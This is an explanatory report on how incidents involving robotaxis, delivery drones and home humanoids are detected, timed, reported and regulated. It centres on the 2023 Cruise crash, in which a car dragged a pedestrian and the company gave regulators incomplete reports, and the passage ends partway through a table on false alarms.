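# Incident detection, disclosure and response-time rules for robots and driverless vehicles

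## What embodied AI is and how an incident unfolds

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a driverless taxi, delivery drone or humanoid robot. The term excludes chatbots, which have no body, and factory arms that repeat one programmed movement. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) place the field where classical robotics and autonomous software agents overlap, and they acknowledge that the name is partly a marketing device for setting new products apart from older robots. Their definition also requires the system to learn from what it perceives and does. That requirement matters little for incident rules, because a car whose software never changes on the road can still block an ambulance.

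An incident is an event in which such a machine harms someone, damages property, obstructs other people or creates a serious risk of these. The *operator* is the company that runs the machine or fleet and can intervene in its operation. California places the legal duties on the "manufacturer", which there includes a company that fits driving technology to another firm's car. A full set of incident rules would require operators to notice incidents quickly, act on them in time, report them completely and answer for how well they responded. No state or country is known to have enacted the full set, which combines existing laws with proposals.

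### Who can act when a machine goes wrong

In a robotaxi incident, the onboard software acts first. The automated driving system, meaning the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, should bring the car to a *minimal risk condition* when it cannot or should not go on. The California Department of Motor Vehicles regulation *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) has called the term ambiguous. The definition concerns only crash risk, so a car stopped across the exit of a fire station can meet it.

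People support the car's software remotely in two different roles. A *remote assistant* gives the car information, advice or a new goal, such as a path round a parked lorry, while the car's own software keeps driving. A *remote driver* brakes, steers and accelerates in real time. A slow connection does little harm to remote assistance, but it is a serious problem for remote driving, because a car at 25 miles an hour travels more than five metres during a half-second delay. AVSC (2023), a best-practice document from an industry consortium, describes only the assistant's role. In its account, the car meets circumstances beyond its design, comes to a minimal risk condition and requests guidance.

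When a car gets stuck, a remote assistant can suggest a way out, but if the software cannot follow the suggestion, somebody has to drive the car, either remotely or on the spot. California uses the term *vehicle immobilization* for a driverless car that has stopped in an active lane and that a human must retrieve or drive. People often call both remote assistance and remote driving "teleoperation", a word that Connected Automated Driving's *Remote driving* (2025) avoids because the literature does not define it consistently. It is hard to establish how much the fleets depend on remote staff. An investigation by US Senator Markey (2026) found the industry "deeply opaque" about it.

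Field staff are the last resort, and sometimes only they can resolve an incident. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026) reported that during the Fourth of July celebrations of 2026, several cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, ran out of battery in heavy traffic and needed a tow. Remote staff cannot move a car that has no power. Other people at the scene have cruder methods. San Francisco Fire Department reports on driverless cars, published by Mission Local (2023), describe a firefighter who shouted at a car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, banged on its bonnet, and finally smashed its window to stop it advancing on a crew and their hoses.

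Bystanders can do almost nothing about a delivery drone in the air. US rules currently require one pilot to keep the aircraft in sight unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. The agency has proposed a rule, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the pilot's view. It would move responsibility for compliance from the individual pilot to the operating company (DroneXL, 2026). According to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*, a certified company would appoint an operations supervisor, responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators, who would oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary.

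A home humanoid is different again, because the person nearest to it is usually its owner. *NEO Home Robot*, 1X's product page, describes a humanoid that folds laundry, tidies shelves and works through a list of chores alone, with a company "Expert" to guide it through tasks it does not know. 1X also lets owners pilot the robot from anywhere with a phone app and a virtual-reality headset. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report of November 2026, the owner schedules each expert session and admits the expert by voice or phone, and light rings at the robot's ears change colour while a human is in control. This protects privacy but reduces supervision. If the robot falls against a door while the owner is at work, there may be no expert connected to see it. It is then unclear whether the maker or the owner is the operator, since the company's experts intervene only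 by invitation.

### Seven stages and the time between them

Lawmakers can set a *response clock*, a legal time limit, between any two moments in an incident, so it helps to name those moments.

*Onset* is when the machine starts to cause harm, obstruction or serious risk. *Detection* is when the machine or its operator identifies this, and the interval between the two is the detection time. A *human is engaged* once a person with some power over the machine starts work on the case. A recorded greeting or a clerk who can only take notes does not count. *Stabilisation* is when the danger stops growing, and *clearance* is when the machine no longer endangers or obstructs anyone. Afterwards the operator *tells the authority* what happened and *corrects the cause*, in that machine and in any others with the same fault.

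Suppose a robotaxi stops in the street at two in the afternoon, blocking the exit of a fire station.

| Stage | What happens | Time | Interval since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | The car stops across the exit | 14:00:00 | – |
| Detection | The software registers that the car is stuck and sends a request for help | 14:01:00 | Detection time: 1 minute |
| Human engaged | A remote assistant opens the camera feeds and takes on the case | 14:03:00 | Engagement time: 2 minutes |
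| Danger stabilised | The assistant holds the car still so that crews can work around it; the fire dispatcher sends an engine from another station | 14:05:00 | Stabilisation time: 2 minutes |
| Scene cleared | A field worker arrives and drives the car away | 14:14:00 | Removal time: 9 minutes |
| Authority told | The operator reports to the regulator | 10:14 next day | Notification time: 20 hours |
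| Cause corrected | The operator installs a software fix across the fleet | 21 days after the report | Correction time: 21 days |

Meanwhile, an alarm sounds in the fire station at 14:01:30. A firefighter calls the operator's emergency number at 14:02:00. A call handler answers twenty seconds later but cannot move the car.

The company could truthfully give any of four figures as its response time. The call handler answered in 20 seconds, and the remote assistant took up the car's request in two minutes. The danger was under control five minutes after the car stopped. The *clearance time*, which runs from onset until the machine is out of everyone's way, was 14 minutes. That is 42 times the shortest figure, and it is the only one that shows when the crew's own engine could leave. A law that required only a prompt response would let the company choose any of the four.

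Real incidents do not always follow the table's order. A drone may land itself before anyone at the company looks at a screen, and a regulator may learn of a crash from the news. The legal deadline for the report may also be counted from an event before clearance, such as the crash.

Driverless cars have blocked fire stations in San Francisco. The City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (August 2023) listed obstruction of station entrances and exits as a category of interference, and noted that Cruise and Waymo did not disclose how often their cars stopped unexpectedly. Fire department reports published by Mission Local include several such cases. On 5 June 2023 a Waymo car blocked Engine 2 inside its station during an urgent call, and took over two minutes to move while a flustered Waymo employee tried to override it. Two days later a driverless car blocked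 the same engine. The crew reached a Waymo employee remotely, and it "took over 8 minutes" to put the car into manual mode. It is unclear from the entry whether the eight minutes began when the car stopped or when the employee came on the line. On 9 May a Waymo attendant could neither move a car that was blocking a fire truck on its way into a station nor let the firefighter move it, and the truck drove round the block.

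In 2026, emergency crews told federal regulators that driverless cars were still blocking station bays, according to HotHardware's *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026), an AI-generated summary in that organisation's incident monitor, describes a Waymo car that blocked crews for over three minutes at a fatal gas explosion while a remote dispatcher asked for an officer's identification. The check has some value, since a company that moved its cars at any stranger's request would create a different danger. But the car was still blocking the road after a human became involved, and a regulator who timed only the first human contact would have missed that delay.

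### Why the clocks must be fast, and why stopping is not always safe

Most software faults can wait a little while for a fix, because a company can withdraw a bad update or restore a database from a backup. Hospital systems are among the exceptions. Perlo and colleagues argue that embodied systems can cause immediate physical damage more easily than purely virtual ones, and withdrawing an update does not undo an injury.

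A car at 25 miles an hour covers about eleven metres in a second, so a remote human will rarely prevent a collision, and the onboard software has to do it. The 
speed of the human response affects what happens afterwards, such as how long an injured person waits for help or whether another vehicle hits the wreck. When a vehicle is blocking the way, the harm from each minute of delay depends on who is waiting. A robotaxi stalled in an empty car park can stay there for an hour with little harm. *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, a July 2026 call to action from NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, described a pattern of driverless cars entering emergency scenes and blocking ambulances and firefighters, for whom "every second matters".

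Stopping at the first sign of trouble lowers the risk of a crash for one car and is often a good response on a quiet street, but hundreds of cars stopping at once can close a road. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco, and more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA. People had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand, and Waymo vehicles delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes.

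A drone can hover only as long as its battery lasts, so its safe state is on the ground, and how safe that is depends on what lies below. Stopping safely is hardest for humanoids. Prather and Keller (2025) explain in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report from a study group of the engineering body IEEE, that two-legged robots must balance actively all the time. If one fails badly, a machine of more than 60 kg may topple and trap whatever is underneath, including a pet or a toddler. They add that most existing robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stands stably by itself.

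This difficulty also applies to the emergency stop. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* argues that cutting the power makes a fixed arm safe but makes a humanoid fall, which may do more harm than the hazard that prompted the stop. The article has ties to a vendor, though the physics does not depend on the source. The danger varies with the robot. NEO has a soft body and weighs 30 kg, while the humanoids in the IEEE group's study average 66 kg. It can still lose its footing, and SMARTmania reports that it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher in an early press trial, with a human steering it.

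Humanoids typically respond to a stop command with the same fixed manoeuvre, whatever they are doing. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) proposes pairing a learned stopping manoeuvre with estimators that predict whether the robot can stop safely from its current state. If it can't, the robot switches to damping, in which the joints resist movement. A response-time clock that ends when a humanoid's power goes off would end too early, because the danger lasts until the robot is at rest and nobody is beneath it.

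### Which parts of the regime exist

California appears to have gone furthest, with time limits for answering emergency crews and for moving stopped vehicles. It also requires companies to submit a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The safety case must describe how the company responds to incidents, tests its response plans, and looks for root causes. The law therefore makes companies describe how they correct problems, but its definition of a safety case sets no deadline for finishing the correction.

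Britain has worded the general duty most broadly. Section 12 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets ministers license operators of vehicles with nobody in charge on board, with the aim that each operator have "general responsibility for the detection of, and response to, problems" during a journey. The section sets no time limits, and the August 2024 text of the Act marked it as not yet in force. The FAA's drone rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, days before its deadline, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). For robots in general, Perlo and colleagues propose compulsory testing and certification, and clearer liability.

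At the federal level in the United States, NHTSA's call to action sets no binding time limits. A bill that Representative Kevin Mullin announced in July 2026 would require companies to run an emergency hotline with a 30-second response standard and to keep their vehicles out of an area within two minutes of an official notice, or face civil penalties (Holland & Knight, 2026). In the invented case, the company would have met the hotline standard by answering in 20 seconds, but its car would still have blocked the fire station for nearly twelve more minutes.

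## The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then moved again, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (six metres). She survived with severe injuries. Cruise briefed its regulators the next day without mentioning the dragging, and three weeks later California took Cruise's driverless cars off the road.

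The fullest account is a report by Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that Cruise and its owner, General Motors (GM), hired to examine Cruise's dealings with regulators. Cruise filed it with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), together with a technical annex by the engineering firm Exponent (Cruise, 2024). The lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that GM was also a client and that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merges the timelines of the two documents and advises readers to assume that both show Cruise in the best possible light. This advice matters more for the lawyers' conclusions about motive than for the timings of the crash, most of which come from the car's own data.

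### From the first impact to the final stop

The Cruise car, with nobody on board, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan. When the light changed, both cars accelerated across the junction towards a crosswalk on the far side. The pedestrian entered that crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The times below count from the moment the Cruise car touched her.

| Seconds | On the road | In the Cruise car's software |
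|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into the Cruise car's lane | It predicts that she will be clear in time, and the car keeps accelerating |
| −4.7 | She pauses in the Nissan's lane | The predicted paths of woman and Nissan fit a collision, but the software does not consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | Tracking of her becomes intermittent within a second |
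| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead | No braking yet |
| −0.25 | The car, now at 19.1 mph, starts to brake and steer right | It detects occupied space ahead, without a reliable track of what fills it |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph | It registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | – |
| 1.78 | The car stops | It does not accept this as a place to stay |
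| 1.83 | The car moves off with her underneath | It begins a pull-over manoeuvre |
| 3.8 | A wheel spins as her body resists the motion | Traction control cuts in |
| 5.8 | The car begins its final stop | Mismatched wheel rotation triggers a fault state |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having reached 7.7 mph | It has still not recognised a person under the car |

Exponent calculated that the Cruise car would have avoided the pedestrian if it had issued a brake command 0.78 seconds before contact. She landed in the lane at that same moment, which left no time to react to her being there. The car had a better opportunity two seconds earlier, when the Nissan hit her in full view of the Cruise car's cameras. Koopman criticises the software for losing track of a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just struck a few feet away. Exponent still concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable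 even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact, which is hard to reconcile with its own braking figure. It also judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her.

In Exponent's view, an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and, unlike the car, would have investigated before going any further.

Two errors set the car moving again. The collision system worked out where the impact had occurred from the positions of nearby objects just before it. The car's body hid most of the woman from its lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance, leaving only one raised leg in view, bent out towards the next lane. The system therefore placed her at the side of the car. It rated a side impact as less severe than a frontal one, so it ordered a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but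 its digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the car drove on to find another place to stop.

The software had by this point stopped identifying her as a person, but that made no difference because Cruise's collision system treated anything other than a vehicle as a vulnerable road user. The damaging mistake was about her position. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout the dragging, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never tracked them. Exponent found no broken sensor or software malfunction, and Koopman concludes that a system can work as built and still be inadequate to the situation. The manoeuvre ended early only because of the trouble with the wheel. Otherwise, the car could have gone on for up to 100 feet in search of a place to stop.

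### When Cruise learned of the dragging

Cruise's remote assistants, contractors in Arizona, connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still moving. According to Cruise's notes from interviews with them the following week, one said "you could see and hear the bumps", and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview these two, and Fortune (2024) reported that investigators could not determine exactly what the team had seen.

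Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services. A bystander called them two minutes after the crash. When the crews arrived, they spoke to the remote assistants through the car and told them to keep it still.

News of the crash spread slowly within Cruise. Twenty minutes after the crash, the company's incident team rated it a minor collision, based on the remote centre's description, and took two hours to raise it to the highest level. A contractor at the scene photographed blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped. Cruise told him to bring his phone in rather than post the pictures to the usual channel, and the pictures didn't reach the incident database until about 2:20 a.m. The full 45-second video from nine cameras was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system alerted nobody until the rest of the car's data had uploaded at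 6:28 a.m.

At 3:45 a.m. the director of systems integrity, who had been studying data from the remote centre, posted in the company's crisis channel that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. Seventy-seven employees were in the channel. More than 100 people attended a 6:00 meeting where the dragging was discussed, and the senior leadership team discussed it at 6:45.

Cruise's detection time was either a few seconds or more than six hours, depending on whether the contractors' knowledge counts as the operator's. A human was engaged almost at once, so Cruise would have met most response-time limits.

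Engineers asked that day whether Cruise should ground the fleet until it had a fix. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The cars kept driving in San Francisco for another three weeks.

### What Cruise told its regulators

Cruise's staff planned to play the full video at the meetings of 3 October and wait for questions. They did not plan to raise the dragging themselves, although notes from a preparatory meeting record that the deputy general counsel considered it the "biggest issue".

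The federal regulator, NHTSA, met Cruise by video call at 10:30 a.m. The presenter's home internet connection kept failing, and at least two of those present recalled that he paused the video after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise described what the rest of the video showed. The company sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. An hour later it filed the written report then due within one day of a crash, but the report left out the dragging. A paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging had drafted it, and the deputy general counsel and the communications director were responsible for approving it. In the ten-day report, Cruise said there were no updates and repeated the same account. NHTSA's order explicitly required "post-crash details", but Cruise did not include the dragging in any of these reports until 3 November, after GM had pressed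 it to do so.

Accounts still differ on how much of the video Cruise showed the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) at 11:30 a.m. In its suspension order, the California DMV (2023) said that the footage ended when the car first stopped, that Cruise disclosed no further movement, and that the department learned of the movement from another agency. Most of the Cruise staff who attended remembered playing the full video, with glitches, but one agreed with the DMV. A forensic search of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had more likely than not at least tried to play the full version, but called the dispute beside the point because nobody had told the DMV that the car dragged a woman. Some employees later recalled that a colleague was relieved the department had not noticed.

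Cruise telephoned the CPUC, which regulates paid passenger services, that afternoon and reported a collision but not what followed. Cruise's employee said that he had offered to show the video. The commission's analyst swore that he had not, though internal messages from before the dispute lend some support to the employee's version. On 5 October the commission requested a written account within 14 days. Cruise replied on the fourteenth day and attached the full video. In the written account, Cruise mentioned that the car had pulled over but not that anyone was under it.

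The facts came out in only one meeting that day. At 3:30 p.m., Cruise showed the video to San Francisco's fire, police and transport officials over a connection that worked. The officials had it replayed several times and asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath, and Cruise confirmed that it had. Well into the afternoon, Cruise's press staff were still telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting her, though senior press staff had known for hours that it had not.

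Quinn Emanuel blamed all this on poor leadership, bad judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and found no proof that anyone had set out to mislead them. It reasoned that a company trying to conceal what happened was unlikely to have sent NHTSA the video the same day. That argument has some force, but the criminal case contradicted the finding. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The charge included an intent "to impede, obstruct, or influence" that investigation.

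### Which faults a deadline would have fixed

A deadline alone would not have fixed any of the three separate things that went wrong. The software lost track of the pedestrian and then misjudged where she was, the car responded to the collision by driving on, and Cruise gave its regulators an incomplete account.

The misrecognition happened too quickly for anyone to intervene, so only better sensing, prediction and testing could have prevented it. The decision to drive on was almost as quick, since the car moved again a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Five seconds is a very fast human response, six times faster than the hotline standard in the bill now before Congress, but it still came after the dragging had begun. A rule about the car's behaviour would have helped more. Koopman recommends that after detecting a collision, a car wait briefly for remote assistance and not move until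 the position of everyone nearby is clear, including anyone who might be underneath.

A car that follows that rule may block a lane while it waits. Koopman suspects that public anger about stranded robotaxis encouraged designs that automatically move the car out of traffic. If so, a legal time limit for clearing the road could make such injuries more likely unless it exempts cars that may have hit someone.

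Cruise met most of its disclosure deadlines. It filed NHTSA's one-day report about 17 hours after the crash and the ten-day report on the eighth day, and it answered the CPUC on the due date. All three filings were incomplete. Cruise had left a paralegal to decide alone whether the ten-day report needed any new facts. Quinn Emanuel recommended that a regulatory lawyer and either a safety chief or a senior engineer approve every crash report, and that Cruise amend its reports promptly when it learned more.

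A deadline might have shortened the DMV's wait for the footage, but only if missing it carried a penalty. On 10 October the department demanded a full video by midnight, and Cruise did not upload the version the DMV wanted until the 13th. Cruise also did not think it owed the DMV a written crash report, because the state's requirement then covered only cars on testing permits and this one was operating under a deployment permit. California has since extended the requirement to cars on deployment permits.

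### Penalties and the end of the service

| Authority | Date | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | 24 October 2023 | Suspension of the deployment and driverless testing permits, with no end date |
| CPUC | January 2024 | Cruise offered to settle for $75,000 |
| NHTSA | 30 September 2024 | $1.5 million civil penalty |
| US Justice Department | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine |

The California DMV suspended both permits, though some secondary accounts describe them as revoked. Chapman's Associated Press story *NHTSA* (2024) says that the department revoked Cruise's licence, and the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for legislators, uses both words. The DMV's order says "suspended", and its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) applies the word to both permits and says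 that Cruise could apply to have them reinstated. The suspension did not affect Cruise's permit to test with a safety driver on board.

Two months earlier, after Cruise cars blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine, the DMV had only arranged for Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. Its only formal powers then were to suspend or revoke a permit, though it has since gained graded ones. Koopman argues that the failure to disclose shut Cruise down more than the crash did. The DMV's stated grounds only partly support him, because they include both misrepresentation and a finding that the cars were not safe for public operation.

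Fortune (2024) put the possible CPUC fine at $1.5 million, twenty times Cruise's offer. A judge refused the company's request for mediation and ordered it to answer questions about the proposed settlement in February 2024. The federal penalties carried further conditions, including regular reports on operations and quarterly meetings with NHTSA (Transport Topics, *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash*). Under NHTSA's consent order, Cruise also stated that it had reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them, so October 2023 was not the only time it had left details out. The criminal fine came with a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back a charge while the company keeps to set terms (Claims Journal, 2024).

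The two federal penalties total $2 million. Cruise paid the injured woman more than $8 million, according to a news report cited in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024). Losing the permits did more damage than the fines because it halted the driverless service in the company's home city. Within days Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere else, and on 2 November it filed a recall of 950 vehicles, with a software update that would have kept the car still after the impact.

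Vogt resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise never regained permission to run driverless cars in California. GM announced in 2024 that it would stop funding the company, and confirmation that the robotaxi service would not return came in February 2025. According to the California Assembly paper, GM still uses the technology in Super Cruise, a driver-assistance system for private cars.

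## How incidents are detected

An operator can learn of an incident from the machine's sensors, from its own monitoring of the fleet, or from people outside the company. These channels use different evidence and miss different incidents. All three had detected the Cruise crash within two minutes, but none gave the company complete information about it.

### The machine's own sensors

A driverless car has cameras, radar and lidar to observe the road, and accelerometers, gyroscopes and wheel-speed sensors to measure its motion. Fault monitors check that the sensors, computers and brakes are working. The software raises an alarm when it predicts or detects a collision, or when a reading crosses a threshold.

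The simplest collision sensor is an accelerometer, which can detect a hard impact because the impact changes a vehicle's speed faster than braking does. *Low-Power Impact Detection and Localization on Forklifts Using Wireless IMU Sensors* (2025) describes a system that uses several motion sensors and fixed thresholds to detect a blow to a forklift and locate it. The paper leaves thresholds that adapt to different vehicles for future work. Collisions are harder to detect on a heavy vehicle. A two-tonne car that knocks over a 70 kg pedestrian at walking pace loses only about 3% of its speed, which is easy to confuse with the effect of a bump in the road.

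Driverless cars need to detect obstacles before they hit them. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a monitor that calculates the strip of road the car's body will sweep through and keeps only the lidar points inside it. In simulated tests, a car drove at constant speed towards an obstacle, on a straight road or a curve, and the researchers recorded whether an emergency stop after the first detection avoided contact. Every run was on a collision course, so the tests measure how often the monitor fails to detect an obstacle in time, but not how often it would brake unnecessarily.

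Detection works best when a whole person is in view. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had stepped out from behind a tall SUV near a school in Santa Monica. According to Waymo's account in Fox News' *Driverless Waymo vehicle strikes child in California* (2026), the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company then called 911, and the car stayed at the scene until police released it. Police reported no injury. Waymo's statement does not give the time between the contact and the call.

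The space under and beside a car is harder to observe. In October 2025 a cat sat down partly under the front corner of a Waymo car that was picking up passengers in San Francisco, according to the company's federal report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The car drove off and killed it. OECD's *Waymo Autonomous Vehicles Involved in Animal Deaths and Safety Concerns* (2025) attributes the death to the car not detecting the animal under it, and mentions a pedestrian who was trying to intervene. The following month a Waymo car in Arizona stopped and stayed on the foot of a teenager who was getting out, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. A car resting on a foot is stationary, so its accelerometers have almost nothing to measure.

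A robot arm can sense contact through its joints. Its controller calculates the torque, or turning force, that each motor should need for the planned movement, and compares this with the torque that sensors measure. A large difference means that something is pushing back, and the arm stops. The controller may miss a slow squeeze, or a light touch while the robot carries a load of unknown weight, because the difference can fall within the calculation's normal error. Detection is harder for humanoids doing housework, which consists largely of deliberate contact with doors, dishes and furniture. The robot cannot tell from force alone whether it is pressing on a cushion or a person.

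A robot senses a fall by combining readings from gyroscopes, which measure how fast its body is rotating, and accelerometers, which indicate which way is down. Pressure sensors in the feet can also warn when the weight shifts too far. None of these sensors can identify who is underneath a falling robot.

### Runtime failure detection in robots

Many failures produce no unusual force. For example, a robot may move exactly as planned and still leave a pan on the edge of a hob. Researchers are therefore developing software that detects failures from video or from the internal activity of the robot's control model.

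Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, worked with vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A second, much smaller network reads the control model's internal activity and gives a risk score at each moment. The detector raises an alarm when

risk score > typical score at that moment in successful runs + margin

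A wide margin produces fewer false alarms and more misses. The researchers added reworded instructions and cluttered scenes to the data used to train the detector and set its margin. They then tested it in simulation and on a real robot arm. The tests on the arm used new objects, new tasks and different lighting.

The detector's score is F1, a number between 0 and 1 that combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. With one control model on the real arm, the extra data raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.54. A rule that called every run a failure would have scored 0.73, because well over half the runs did fail. With another control model, the detector scored 0.81 and the same rule would have scored 0.77. The detector's scores are averages over nine settings of the margin. A well-chosen setting could do better, but an operator has to choose it before knowing what conditions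 the robot will meet.

The same problem limits *Foresight* (2026), a detector built on a model that predicts the results of a robot's actions. Its statistical limit on false alarms holds only if the robot works in conditions like those used to calibrate the detector, which is a strong assumption for robots in other people's homes. The model also needs so much computation that the alarm may come too late in fast tasks.

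*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 AI models that judge from a recording whether a robot has completed its task. It used 2,197 attempts from 14 public collections, and three-quarters of the failures had happened naturally. The best model had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on failed attempts and its accuracy on successful ones. The models did well when the outcome was visible in how an object moved, but none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depended on contact between parts. When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to report success.

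The top scorer, Gemini 3 Flash, dates from 2025, and newer models may do better. The test covered failed tasks rather than injuries, and it used finished attempts, so it did not measure detection times. The weakness on contact still matters for incident rules because investigators will often need to know whether the robot touched someone.

### The operator's fleet monitoring

Vehicles send their operator a stream of data that typically includes position, speed, battery level, fault codes and the state of the connection. Staff can view the camera feeds when needed. An alarm may come from a car's request for help, a lost connection, or a rule such as "stationary in a traffic lane for more than a minute". An operator can also spot a pattern that no single car can detect, such as ten cars stuck on the same street.

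California makes this monitoring a condition of a permit. Under California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a manufacturer must certify that it continuously monitors the status and functioning of each car, and of the two-way communication link, whenever nobody is in the driver's seat. The system must include a redundant communications network, so that one failed connection does not cut the car off. The manufacturer must also describe:

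- what data it monitors, and how
- what backups and vehicle functions take over if the link weakens or fails
- how its staff deal with a car that has entered a minimal risk condition.

The California DMV imposes the same duties on driverless cars that are still in testing. The monitoring clauses do not set a maximum detection time, list the events that must raise an alarm, or require a person to watch the data. The department can question a weak plan when it reviews the application, but it has no detection time limit to enforce afterwards.

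Fleet monitoring may miss an incident if the car has not recognised a problem. The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, after three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo said that the construction-zone encounters involved no collision or injury. An impact sensor cannot detect an incident without a collision, and a car driving smoothly past roadworks may not trigger a fault code. The operator would need software that compares the car's route with current closures, or a person watching at the right moment.

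Hard braking is easier to detect automatically. California requires companies with testing permits to report any braking by the automated system that exceeds 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and cuts the car's speed by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph). The report must say what kind of object triggered the braking, or that the software recognised none, so the data can reveal both near misses and braking for objects that weren't there. The rule covers only roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, which excludes most residential streets. It would also miss slow events, such as the Cruise car dragging a pedestrian.

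A company can also lose track of a warning that its own staff or contractors have noticed, as Cruise did.

### Passengers, police and other outsiders

People outside the company can notice things that no sensor measures. Sensors can measure the force of a crash, for example, but often only a passenger can report pain. In September 2026, another car hit the back of a Waymo vehicle that was waiting at a red light in Atlanta. In its federal report, copied in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, Waymo wrote that a passenger "alleged moderate injury".

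Focal News' *Nearly Half of Police-Reported Waymo Crashes in Metro Phoenix Were Hit-and-Runs* (2026) found that the other driver fled in 43 of 88 crashes over four years. Waymo disputes that its cars are more prone to such crashes. In these cases, the police depend heavily on the robotaxi's recordings and on any passengers or bystanders.

Public video is another source. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the Interstate 280 incident became widely known through a viral clip. California's DMV can demand information from a company based on a credible report from the public or on a public website. Since July 2026, California police officers have also been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, and the company must forward the notice to the DMV. At a traffic stop, the officer leaves the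 notice with the car's registration papers or hands it to a company representative at the scene. If the notice is left in the car, the company may not see it until an employee checks.

This channel fails where there are no witnesses, such as on an empty street at night. In a private home, the only witness may be the person the robot injured. Witnesses may also not know which company to call. The pedestrian near the cat in San Francisco saw the danger before the car moved, and so before any collision alarm, but a warning helps only if it reaches someone who can keep the car stopped.

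### Missed incidents and false alarms

Every detector needs a threshold, and setting it means trading missed incidents against false alarms. Suppose a large fleet registers a million contact events a day. Nearly all are slammed doors, kerbs and loose gravel, but ten are injuries. The fleet's detector catches 99% of the injuries and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else.

True alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 a day

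False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 a day

Share of alarms that are real: 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

The detector mistakes one harmless event in a thousand for an injury. Because harmless events outnumber injuries by about 100,000 to one, 99 of every 100 alarms are false. If a person spends two minutes on each alarm, the reviews take about 34 hours a day. A large company could pay for that, but it is harder to keep reviewers attentive when almost everything they see is harmless.

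The table uses invented error rates to compare two ways to reduce the load. The first, a stricter threshold, catches 80% of injuries and flags 0.01% of harmless events. The second keeps the original detector and adds an automatic check of each alarm, which passes 95% of real alarms and rejects 95% of false ones.

| Detector | Injuries caught per day | Injuries missed per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
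|---|---|---|---|---|
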